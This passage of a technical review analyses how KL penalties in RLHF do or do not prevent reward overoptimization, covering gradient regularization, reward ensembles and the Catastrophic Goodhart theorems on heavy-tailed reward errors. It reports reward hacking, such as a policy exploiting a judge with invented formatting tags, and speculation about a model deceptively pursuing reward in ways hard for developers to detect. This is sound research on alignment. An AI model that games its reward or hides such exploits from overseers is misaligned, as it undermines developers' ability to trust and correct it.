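Korbak and colleagues argued that the KL term, rather than reward maximization, explains why penalized training succeeds. Their evidence was generative distributional control, a related method that also trains a model towards a target distribution. It measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction, so it is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. It does about as well as penalized training, whereas reinforcement learning without a KL term degenerates.

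This is a good argument that a penalty protects fluency and variety, but the penalty offers much less protection against errors in the reward. In the example, the update counted the reward model's mistake about C as evidence like any other. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to approximate the right one. A faulty reward model gives the wrong target, and better inference only brings the policy closer to it. Their analysis took the reward model as given, and they acknowledged that the analysis offers limited guidance on choosing hyperparameters, so a designer still has to find λ some other way.

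Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) cared about the form of the policy for a different reason. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, they hoped that after RLHF a pretrained language model would still predict text, only with an added condition, such as the next answer being helpful. They feared that training might instead produce an agent that pursues reward, possibly by deception. If the Bayesian result holds in practice, a KL penalty should make it more likely that the model remains a predictor.

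They therefore considered the early-stopping result somewhat irrelevant, because it concerns how much reward a policy earns and they were asking how a policy generalizes to new situations. They also pointed out that the penalized policies must have learned something different, since those policies earned more proxy reward at the same KL divergence. Still, they thought the most likely explanation was that any form of KL regularization is enough, including halting at a KL threshold or PPO's restraint on each update. They didn't believe that the proof of convergence to a Bayesian posterior covers these implicit forms, but they thought such proofs only suggest how real training behaves anyway.

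Models trained with RLHF often concentrate on a few high-reward responses and rarely produce others that may be equally good. A true posterior would keep them all in proportion to their prior probabilities, so this is one sign that real training departs from the theory. Hubinger and colleagues also recommended bounded rewards to limit the size of the update. If all rewards lie between 0 and B, the odds between any two responses can change by a factor of at most exp(B/λ).

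The 2022 experiment supports the claim that a penalty produces a different policy, but the only difference it measured was that the penalized policies had larger reward errors. Hubinger and colleagues would need to know how penalized and early-stopped policies with the same KL divergence behave on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, which the experiment did not test.

### Later tests of the penalty

Later experiments have tested penalties with other models and training algorithms. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some experiments, they mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human labelers. With a single reward model, they needed a λ of 0.2 to eliminate the decline in gold score, and a penalty that large noticeably reduced the final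 score.

They then trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. One method used the lowest of the five scores as the reward, and another used the average score minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. Without a KL penalty, both methods reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with λ of only 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing performance.

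Both results are consistent with early stopping. A penalty strong enough to prevent any decline may stop the policy well before the peak. The ensemble changes the proxy reward itself, so it can change the curve as well as the stopping point. In their main comparison, the researchers chose the penalty for each method based on its final gold score, which a designer without a gold model could not do.

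A recent comparison is harder to reconcile with the 2022 finding. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions, using a reward model fitted to the preferences of GPT-4.1 Nano. They compared training with no penalty, a KL penalty, a KL penalty with a periodically reset reference policy, and their own method, gradient regularization. They used early stopping with every method. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred each model's responses to reference responses.

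| | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The penalty added between 4 and 9 percentage points, whereas the second and third rows should be about equal if it did nothing beyond early stopping. The difference in algorithms might explain this. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch of responses, which reduced their algorithm to a simple policy gradient without PPO's limit on each update. Their unpenalized runs may therefore have lacked the limit that made the penalty redundant in 2022. They also searched for the best λ at each model size, which gave the penalized method several attempts.

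The resets provide a sharper test of whether KL divergence alone determines true reward. Each time the researchers reset the reference policy to the current policy, the next round of training multiplied the probabilities by exp(U/λ) again. After k rounds, the ideal policy is

π₀ · exp(kU/λ), rescaled to sum to one,

which is also the optimum for a single run with the weaker penalty λ/k. In theory, resets should do no more than weaken the penalty.

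In practice, when a separate gold model judged summaries of Reddit posts, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with resets scored higher at a given KL divergence than policies trained with any fixed λ. In one comparison, λ = 0.3 with resets and λ = 0.06 without them gave similar proxy scores after 1,200 steps, as the formula predicts, but the gold score was significantly higher with resets. Resets raised the win rate for three of four models, in one case from 62.2% to 78.1%, and made almost no difference for the fourth. Weakening the penalty gradually, without moving the reference, gave only part of the benefit. The training path can therefore affect the true reward even when the proxy reward and the theoretical optimum are the same.

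Ackermann and colleagues explain the improvement in terms of how steep the proxy reward is. Suppose two nearly identical responses receive very different proxy rewards. If the true reward changes smoothly, the reward model must be wrong about at least one of them, so sharp peaks in the proxy reward are likely to be errors. Between resets, the gradient of the proxy reward first grew, then shrank once the reward levelled off. As the gradient shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current outputs.

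Gradient regularization penalizes this steepness directly by subtracting a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective, and it uses no KL penalty. The algorithm estimates the effect of this term by computing the gradient, moving the parameters slightly along it and computing the gradient again. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution, which does not describe a language model choosing words. The researchers warn that if a reward is wrong over a broad, flat region, their method might steer the policy towards the error.

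They repeated the whole procedure twice more for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with new initial policies and reward models. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty all three times, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. But the results for the KL penalty alone ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%, so the quality of the reward model and starting policy mattered more than the method. Resets did best with the most accurate of the three reward models.

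The value of a KL penalty also depended on how easily the policy could exploit the reward. On grade-school maths problems with a rule that checked the answer and its format, a 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 52.1% accuracy without a penalty and 44.2% with one. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty made almost no difference. When the researchers replaced the rule for correctness with a small language model as the judge, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty. In similar runs, the policy had learned to exploit the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented formatting tags. The larger model's accuracy rose to 55.5% with a penalty and to 67.8% with gradient regularization. These results were measured after training, without the early stopping used in the instruction-following tests, so some of the penalty's advantage may come from halting drift in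 time. The researchers also did not tune λ for the maths tasks.

Ackermann and colleagues note that the technical reports for GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 describe training without a KL penalty, while Kimi K2's developers kept one.

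## How heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL penalty

A designer who distrusts a reward model can raise λ, and a large enough penalty prevented overoptimization in the experiments by Coste and colleagues. But in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that no λ is large enough if the reward model's errors have heavy tails. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy, without improving true reward. The researchers named this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Despite the name, the definition requires only that optimization fail to increase true reward, not that it reduce it.

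### What makes a tail heavy

The tail of a distribution is the probability P(X > t) of exceeding a high value t. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if

exp(at) · P(X > t) → ∞ as t → ∞, for every a > 0.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every a > 0, the product exp(at) · P(X > t) goes to infinity as t grows. An exponential tail, P(X > t) = exp(−t), is not heavy, because with a = 0.5 the product is exp(−0.5t), which goes to zero. Normal tails shrink even faster. Power laws such as t⁻³ are heavy-tailed, as are log-normal distributions and tails like exp(−√t). Financial returns are a standard real-world example of heavy tails.

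Equivalently, the ratio of log(1/P(X > t)) to t shrinks to zero as t grows. The table gives this ratio for four tails.

| Tail | t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 5.3 | 50 | 500 |
| exp(−t) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| exp(−√t) | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| t⁻³ | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

A language model with a length limit can produce only finitely many responses, so its reward has a maximum and, strictly speaking, cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the term for a different property. It rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and calls the tail heavy when many responses score close to 1.

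### A high average from a rare event

Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean. For any target M and any ε > 0, there is another distribution P whose mean exceeds M and whose KL divergence from Q is less than ε.

The proof constructs P using a high threshold t and a constant c. It raises the total probability of values above t to c/t, keeping their relative proportions, and scales down the probability of everything below t to compensate. The values above t then contribute at least c to the mean. The contribution from the rest of the distribution falls very little, so the mean rises by about c or more.

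Only two probability ratios enter the KL divergence, one for values above t and one for values below it:

KL = (c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(X > t) ) + (1 − c/t) · log( (1 − c/t) / (1 − P(X > t)) ).

As t grows, the second term goes to zero. The first term is less than c · log(1/P(X > t)) / t, which is c times the ratio in the table. With a heavy tail, that ratio also goes to zero, so the KL divergence vanishes while the mean stays at least c higher. Since c can be any number, the mean can be as high as desired.

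Suppose the error exceeds t with probability t⁻³ for every t above 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75, so most draws look unremarkable. An error above 1,000 occurs once in a billion draws, and the errors above 1,000 average 1,500. Raising their probability to 1% therefore lifts the mean by 0.01 × 1,500 = 15. The KL divergence is 0.01 × log(10⁷) = 0.16 nats for the values above the threshold, minus 0.01 for those below, or about 0.15 in total. Higher thresholds give the same lift for far less:

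| Threshold | Original probability | New probability | Rise in mean | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 15 | 0.0003 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 15 | 0.0000004 |

For a normally distributed error with the same variance, raising the mean by 15 requires a KL divergence of at least 15²/(2 × 0.75) = 150 nats. That is about half a million times the divergence in the second row.

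The mean can even grow while the divergence shrinks. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail also falls like t⁻³. They raise the probability of exceeding the threshold t to t^(−0.8) instead of c/t. In the example above, this would raise the mean by 6 with a divergence of 0.06 nats at a threshold of 1,000, by 24 with 0.0005 nats at a million, and by 95 with 0.000003 nats at a billion.

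### Why the true reward does not rise too

Theorem 2 shows that when the true reward is light-tailed, the extra reward in Theorem 1 does not come with a matching gain in true reward. If the KL divergence is bounded, so is the average true reward, and as the divergence goes to zero, so does any gain in true reward.

The proof relies on the fact that multiplying each probability by an exponential factor, exp(V/λ), as in the formula for π\*, raises the average of V with the least KL divergence. When V is light-tailed, the new average is finite if this tilt is weak enough, and it returns to its starting value as the tilt weakens. If the true reward is normally distributed, its average can rise by at most σ√(2K) at a divergence of K nats, which is the ceiling that Aouad and colleagues used. With σ = 1, this limit is 0.55 in the first row of the table, 0.024 in the second and 0.001 in the third,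 while the average error rises by 15 in every row.

This limit depends only on the distribution of the true reward V, so it holds whether or not the error and V are independent, but it requires V to be light-tailed. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post from May 2024 that preceded the paper, asked what happens when both the error and the true reward are heavy-tailed. The author replied that the average true reward could then take any value, and could even go to infinity while the average error went to minus infinity, because a small KL divergence hardly restricts the average of anything heavy-tailed.

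The definition of a heavy tail also covers only high values, so a true reward with a light upper tail might still have a heavy lower one, with rare but enormous losses. Theorem 2 then limits how much true reward the policy can gain, but not how much it can lose. If the extreme errors coincide with those losses, the policy can end up with far lower true reward than the reference policy, even with almost no KL divergence from it.

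### From numbers to text

Theorem 3 shows that a language model can reproduce the construction even though it outputs tokens rather than numbers. The theorem requires that appending a token has a deterministic result and that the reward depends only on the finished text, and text generation meets both conditions.

The proof first reweights whole responses. It raises the probability of every response with a proxy reward above t by one factor and lowers the probability of every other response by another. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the reweighted and original distributions of responses equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions of rewards. By Theorem 1, this divergence can be as small as desired. The last step turns the reweighted distribution into a policy that chooses each token with the probability it has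 among the reweighted responses that begin with the text so far.

For example, suppose only one response exceeds the threshold, and it is nine tokens long. The reference policy chooses the right token with probability 0.1 at each step, so it writes the whole response once in a billion attempts. The new policy must write it 1% of the time. It chooses the right first token with probability 10.9%, only slightly more than the reference policy's 10%. If it has chosen every token correctly so far, its probability of choosing the next one correctly is 18% for the second token, 55% for the third, 92% for the fourth and above 99% for the rest. The total divergence for the whole response is still 0.15 nats.

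The proof's conditions exclude some other uses of reinforcement learning. In an environment with chance events, an agent cannot directly choose how often an extreme outcome occurs, so the proof does not apply.

The paper's corollary follows from combining the theorems. If the true reward is light-tailed and reward errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, there is a sequence of policies along which average proxy reward goes to infinity and KL divergence from the reference policy approaches zero, while average true reward approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. Neither the theorems nor the corollary assumes that error and true reward are independent.

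### No coefficient is large enough

The derivation of π\* also shows why raising λ does not help. The highest value that the penalized objective can reach is λ log Z, which can also be written as

λ · log E[exp(U/λ)],

with the average taken over the reference policy's responses. Statisticians call this the Donsker–Varadhan formula, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use it to obtain the same exponential form for the best policy under a KL budget.

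For normally distributed rewards with mean μ and standard deviation s, the formula gives μ + s²/(2λ), which is finite for every λ. With the exponential tail exp(−t), it is finite only if λ is greater than 1. With a heavy tail, it is infinite for every λ, because exp(U/λ) eventually grows faster than the probabilities shrink. In the t⁻³ example with λ = 1,000, the product of exp(t/1,000) and the probability density falls until t reaches 4,000, then grows without limit. Z is therefore infinite, and the formula for π\* does not define a policy. The objective has no maximum, because there is always a better policy.

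With λ = 1,000, the change in the first row of the earlier table raises proxy reward by 15 but incurs a penalty of about 150, so it isn't worthwhile. The change in the second row also raises proxy reward by 15, but its penalty is only 0.3. If the penalty is stronger, the policy needs rarer and more extreme errors for the gain to exceed it.

### What such a policy looks like

The policy in the second row matches the reference policy in 99,999 responses out of 100,000. A tester would have to read about 69,000 responses for an even chance of seeing one that differs. Until then, the average proxy reward of the sampled responses would also look normal, because nearly all of the gain comes from the rare responses that differ.

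The 2024 forum post originally called it impossible to tell such a policy from the reference policy by looking at its outputs. A commenter objected that training would have to sample some of the extreme responses to learn to produce them, and that their rewards would be such large outliers that developers could easily catch them. The author accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult".

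The commenter could think of one exception, but considered it much more speculative. A model might come to pursue reward for its own sake, work out what the reward function favours, and produce the extreme responses without ever having tried them in training. The author still worried about future forms of reinforcement learning that optimize better and are harder to inspect, for example if an agent simulated situations internally instead of acting them out, but did not claim that the field was moving in that direction.

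### Selection above a threshold

The work began with two forum posts in 2023, which used a simpler model of optimization. Instead of penalizing KL divergence, they assumed that an optimizer keeps only the outcomes whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold t, and examined how the average true reward changes as t rises. The second post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, proves a result that later became the paper's Theorem 5. If the error X and true reward V are independent and three conditions hold, then

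E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞,

so in the limit selection achieves nothing. The conditions are that V has a finite mean, that X is subexponential, and that V's tail is lighter than X's by more than a factor of t. Subexponential is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. It requires the probability that the sum of two independent draws exceeds a high value to approach twice the probability that a single draw does. In other words, when such a sum is very large, the reason is almost always one very large draw and not two fairly large ones.

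The proof divides the outcomes above the threshold into four groups, using a cut-off h that grows slowly with t:

- If V is below −h, the error must exceed t + h to compensate. Both are unlikely.
- If V is between −h and h, the error must be close to t or above it. The error's tail is so flat there that a high V makes the threshold hardly any easier to reach than a low one, so the distribution of V barely changes.
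- If V is between h and t − h, both numbers are fairly large, which is rare for a subexponential error.
- If V is above t − h, the true reward has almost reached the threshold on its own. Its lighter tail makes this much rarer than an error of the same size.

In the limit, only the outcomes with V between −h and h matter, and their average true reward is the ordinary one.

For a numerical example at finite thresholds, let V be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the independent error have the t⁻³ tail. The average true reward of the selected outcomes is about 1.1 at a threshold of 4, 0.3 at 10 and 0.03 at 100. Mild selection raises the true reward, but strong selection removes nearly all of that gain. Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall, although their curves could also fall below the starting point.

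Independence prevents that here because, for any fixed error, requiring a high proxy reward means requiring the true reward V to be above some level, which can only raise its average. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* also shows how, without independence, selection can do harm even if the errors average zero at every level of true reward. Suppose that whenever the true reward is very low, the error is equally likely to be hugely positive or hugely negative, and its size grows as the true reward falls. The positive errors then give the worst outcomes the highest proxy rewards, and the average true reward of the selected outcomes falls without limit.

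El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reached similar conclusions by measuring the correlation between a measure and a goal among the top-scoring options. With independent, normally distributed errors, the correlation fades to zero as selection tightens, but extremely slowly. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation can become negative, so stricter selection makes the outcome worse. Their results suggest that even with an overall correlation of 0.99, keeping less than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive, and that selecting the top 1% safely would need a correlation of 0.99995. As in the forum post, the goal's average can fall to minus infinity if the error's tail depends on the goal, in their case even when the error's variance is held constant.

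*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which high errors tend to occur when the true reward is low. The true reward is never negative and averages 1. If the error has the t⁻³ tail and the threshold is 100, the paper's formula gives an average true reward of about one millionth after selection, and a stricter threshold pushes it closer to zero. Lighter power-law tails make it fall faster in this example, because a given large error then implies an even lower true reward. The heaviness of the tail therefore doesn't determine by itself how much selection lowers the true reward.

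Kwa and colleagues presented the finished paper at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in December 2024. Moving from selection to a KL penalty made the setting more realistic and removed the need to assume independence, but weakened the conclusion. Theorems 1 and 3, which cover the KL penalty, prove only that certain policies exist, whereas Theorem 5, which covers selection, describes all the outcomes above a threshold.

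### Would training find such a policy?

Kwa and colleagues concede that their low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that the outcome of penalized training depends on its dynamics. The KL divergence might go to zero, but they think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence would both go to infinity. In that case, the true reward might grow too.

With λ = 1, a policy that produces errors above a million in one response out of 100,000 gains 15 in proxy reward and incurs a KL penalty of 0.0003. A policy that produces such an error every time gains 1.5 million and incurs a penalty of 41. If training found these responses, the objective would therefore favor making them more common, and their frequency and the rising KL divergence would both reveal the problem. Theorem 2 would then no longer guarantee that the true reward stays near its starting value,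 but the true reward would not necessarily rise.

Training would also have to find the high-error responses. Ziegler and colleagues sampled two million responses per run. If the reference policy's errors have the t⁻³ tail, that many samples would have about a 0.2% chance of including an error above 1,000 and almost no chance of including one above a million. An optimizer might still reach such errors in stages, since learning to produce one high-error response can make others with even larger errors more likely. Whether it does depends on how the errors are arranged among similar responses, which their distribution alone does not determine.

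Best-of-n sampling does not produce the dangerous policies either, because it applies the same selection to every response instead of concentrating its KL divergence on the rare extremes. With n = 1,000 and the t⁻³ tail, the selected error averages about 13.5, a rise of 12, at a divergence of 5.9 nats. The first policy in the earlier table achieved a larger rise at a divergence of 0.15 nats. Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on how fast the reward can grow under best-of-n for a class of heavy tails that includes exp(−√t) but not power laws.

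With a fixed λ, the problem at least shows up in the KL divergence. With a KL budget, or a controller like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, the divergence stays near its target whatever the policy is doing. Kwa and colleagues think the average true reward then probably ends up no higher than the reference policy's. Their informal argument assumes that training can adjust the quality of ordinary responses, the frequency of reward hacking, and its severity, meaning the size of the errors it exploits. To earn more proxy reward without more KL divergence, training makes the hacking more severe and reduces either its frequency or the quality of ordinary responses. Once most of the proxy reward comes from hacking, reducing its frequency would lose much of that reward, while reducing the quality of ordinary responses would lose almost none.

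Suppose the KL budget is 1 nat, quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the policy can reach errors above a million under the t⁻³ tail. Using the whole budget to improve quality raises it by 1.4. Using it all on hacking allows extreme errors in 2.7% of responses and raises the proxy reward by about 41,000. An even split would raise quality by 1, but the proxy reward would be about 20,000 lower than with hacking alone. The split that maximizes proxy reward raises quality by only about 0.00003. The argument is therefore convincing for an optimizer that can reach errors of any size, but, like the theorems, it does not show that training can reach them.

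Optimization naturally leads to the low-KL policies if the objective rewards a high average proxy reward only up to a point. Kwa and colleagues consider maximizing a bounded function of that average, such as a sigmoid, minus the KL divergence. A policy can get almost all the available reward by hacking the proxy at a negligible divergence. After that, it can improve the objective only by reducing the divergence further. Every near-optimal policy therefore has a true reward close to the reference policy's.

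### Training with artificially heavy tails

Zhang and colleagues tested how heavy-tailed rewards affect training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a smaller reward model, raising the size of each reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. This leaves the ranking of responses unchanged but makes extreme rewards far larger. They made the tails heavier artificially because common reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, as Kwa and colleagues also found. A different, stronger reward model supplied the gold score, and training ran for up to 1,500 steps with λ = 1.

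With a KL penalty and rewards raised to a power, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while the gold score rose and then collapsed. Replacing the KL divergence with a measure that penalizes large probability ratios more heavily kept the gold score from collapsing. Adding heavy-tailed random noise to the rewards, instead of raising them to a power, gave the same pattern.

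This is evidence that heavy tails make overoptimization worse under a KL penalty, but it does not show the behaviour in the theorems, because the gold score collapsed as the divergence grew, not as it vanished. The training algorithm may also have limited the effect. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and, in its usual form, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, no normalized reward can exceed about 2.6, so an error of a million changes the policy no more than an error of a thousand. The argument about KL budgets depends on an incentive for ever more severe hacking, and this normalization removes most of that incentive.

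In a second experiment, the extreme rewards came from the reward model itself. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model with raw token sequences and no prompt, which can earn high rewards for nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the target model's reward kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. The target rewards had a thicker upper tail than a normal distribution. But an exponential tail is also thicker than a normal one and is not heavy in the sense the theorems require, so the reward tail may not have been heavy enough for them to apply.

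Theory has not yet established whether training finds the policies that heavy-tailed errors make possible. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for specific learning algorithms when the reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves the heavy-tailed case to future work.

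## What goes wrong when reward errors are light-tailed

The proofs about heavy tails apply to a reward model only if its errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and mostly found light tails. When the reward is light-tailed, no policy can earn enormous rewards at almost no KL divergence, but overoptimization can still occur because even modest errors do harm if they favour bad responses. The outcome then depends on how the error is related to the true reward.

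### Measuring the tails

Nobody can observe a reward model's errors directly, so Kwa's team measured the rewards it assigns. They reasoned that if those rewards are light-tailed, the errors almost certainly are too. The exception would be if the errors and the true reward were both heavy-tailed but cancelled each other out, which the team did not expect in practice.

The two reward models were an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia, with 1.4 billion parameters, and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Each scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens chosen uniformly at random. Because random tokens look nothing like the output of a real reference policy, Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat, each up to 133 tokens long and starting from five random tokens.

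They judged the tails mainly with quantile plots and the Hill estimator. A quantile plot sorts the rewards and compares them with the values expected from a chosen distribution, so a good match gives a straight line. On a plot against the exponential distribution, the line bends downwards if the tail is lighter than exponential and gets ever steeper if it is heavy. The Hill estimator takes the largest rewards, divides each by the highest reward outside that group, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the tail falls like t⁻ᵃ, the average stays near 1/a as the group size varies, so a t⁻³ tail gives about 0.33.

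The OpenAssistant model's rewards for random tokens looked normally distributed. Starling's rewards for the text from Llama did too, apart from a skew towards low values. The exponential plot bent downwards and the Hill estimator never settled on a value, so nothing suggested a heavy tail.

It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for random tokens were light-tailed. Their upper tail was heavier than a normal one, and the exponential plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimator was about 0.20 for the highest rewards and fluctuated for lower ones. A value of 0.20 would fit a t⁻⁵ tail, but an exponential distribution gives about the same value for its top 1.5% of draws. The estimate also depends on where zero is set, which is arbitrary for a reward model. The researchers gave more weight to the results for Llama's text because Llama is a more realistic reference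 policy.

Sampling 16,000 texts reveals little about rewards that occur less than once in 16,000 texts, and the heavy-tail proofs depend on much rarer events. The team therefore searched for high-scoring inputs with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method that repeatedly changes tokens to raise the score. After 1,000 iterations, the best sequence had a reward of 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's text. Llama would produce that sequence with a log-probability of about −1,340. For a policy that wrote it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama, the KL divergence and the gain in reward would be

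KL ≈ 0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats

gain ≈ 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.026.

(The paper prints the average as 0.3329, but its reported gain is correct only if the average is −0.3329.) This gain is very small for the amount of KL divergence. If rewards are normally distributed, keeping only the best of 630,000 responses has the same KL divergence and raises the average by almost five standard deviations.

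The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it cannot rule out heavy tails, as the researchers acknowledged. Both reward models are also old. More recently, Zhang and colleagues plotted the unmodified scores of their own 0.5-billion-parameter reward model, and these also looked light-tailed, but they did not systematically survey other open models. The thicker tail in their attack experiment arose under a policy trained to exploit the reward model, so it does not show how that model scores text from a reference policy.

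### Rewards that could have heavy tails

Other sources of reward are riskier. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward is its profit, because financial returns are heavy-tailed. Clipping the reward to a fixed range would remove the tail, but the agent would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Clipping does less harm when the reward is only a stand-in for what designers want. Researchers who train agents on Atari games, for example, routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1.

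Ratings without an upper limit are another possible source, because a response might trick a rater into entering an enormous number. A hand-written formula can also produce extreme rewards. Kwa's team showed this by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO, treating a reward model's score as the true reward and adding a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. A controller adjusted λ to aim for a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its responses were mostly "the", and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. The researchers noted that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

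A reward's tail depends on its scale as well as on how it ranks responses. Zhang and colleagues point out that raising a reward with normal tails to the power κ gives it a tail like exp(−t^(2/κ)), which is heavy for any κ above 2. The Bradley–Terry formula treats rewards as log-odds. If the log-odds U are normally distributed, the odds exp(U) are log-normal and therefore heavy-tailed. Training on the odds would therefore introduce the heavy-tail problem even though every response kept its rank.

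### When the error is independent

Kwa and colleagues also proved two results in which optimization succeeds. Theorem 4 concerns the KL penalty. If the error X and the true reward V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the average true reward under the optimal policy grows without limit as λ falls to zero. Theorem 6 concerns selection above a threshold t. If X and V are independent and X has a sufficiently light tail, then

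E[V | X + V > t] → ∞ as t → ∞

for any V that has a finite mean and no upper limit.

The printed proof of Theorem 4 seems to assume its conclusion. It splits responses at the median proxy reward and bounds the average true reward by a sum in which one term is already taken to be infinite. Under independence, a shorter argument works. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(V/λ) · exp(X/λ), so its average true reward is

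E[V · exp(V/λ) · exp(X/λ)] / E[exp(V/λ) · exp(X/λ)].

Because X and V are independent, the average of exp(X/λ) factors out of both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. This leaves

E[V · exp(V/λ)] / E[exp(V/λ)],

which is exactly what training on the true reward would have achieved with the same λ. Now choose any level c. Compared with responses whose true reward is below c, those above c + 1 gain at least a factor of exp(1/λ) in probability. That factor grows without limit as λ falls, so the average true reward eventually exceeds c, however high c is.

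The error still adds to the KL divergence. Suppose the true reward V and the error X are both normal with standard deviation 1. The optimal policy raises the mean of each by 1/λ, and each accounts for half of the divergence. At 10 nats, the true reward rises by 3.2, compared with 4.5 under a perfect reward model. Independent error of this kind makes optimization less efficient, but it never causes further optimization to reduce the true reward.

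Kwa's team checked the corresponding prediction for best-of-n on made-up distributions. They set the standard deviation of the true reward to twice that of the error and took the best of up to 65,536 draws. With normally distributed error, the average true reward rose steadily as n increased. With most heavy-tailed errors, it rose at first, then began to decline when n was between 100 and 1,000.

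### Exponential tails

Theorem 4 defines light-tailed as not heavy-tailed, which seems too broad because it includes exponential tails. If the error's tail falls like exp(−θt), the penalized objective has no finite optimum once λ ≤ 1/θ, so no optimal policy exists as λ approaches zero, the limit the theorem covers.

The behaviour just above that point shows what happens instead. Let V be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let X be exponential with θ = 1:

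| λ | Rise in true reward | Rise in error | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 10 | 8.0 |
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 100 | 96 |

The true reward never rises by more than 1, while the error and the divergence grow without limit. The theorem requires tails lighter than every exponential, like those of a normal distribution.

Theorem 6 requires that, for the reward error X, the ratio P(X > t+1) / P(X > t) approach zero as t grows. For a normal error with standard deviation 1, this ratio is about 0.003 at t = 5 and keeps falling. For an exponential error with rate θ, it is always exp(−θ), so the theorem does not apply.

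El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyzed selection in this borderline case when the true reward is uniform between 0 and 1. Raising the threshold improves the average true reward until the threshold reaches 1, after which the average stays constant. Because an exponential error is memoryless, raising the threshold by one unit beyond that point reduces every response's chance of passing by the same factor, so the mix of responses that pass does not change. With θ = 10, their formula gives a plateau of 0.90. With θ = 1, where the errors are ten times as large, the plateau is only 0.58, compared with a starting average of 0.5.

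### When the error depends on the true reward

Theorem 4 suggests that true reward should keep rising if reward models have light-tailed errors, yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to dependence between the error and the true reward. A policy optimized toward high errors may activate features that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

They mention two other possibilities. A better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors even though the open ones do not. The second seems unlikely, because the proxy scores in the 2022 experiments grew roughly in proportion to d, as normally distributed rewards would. The best of 60,000 responses scores only about 30% further above average than the best of 1,000 if rewards are normal, but almost four times as far above if they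 have a t⁻³ tail.

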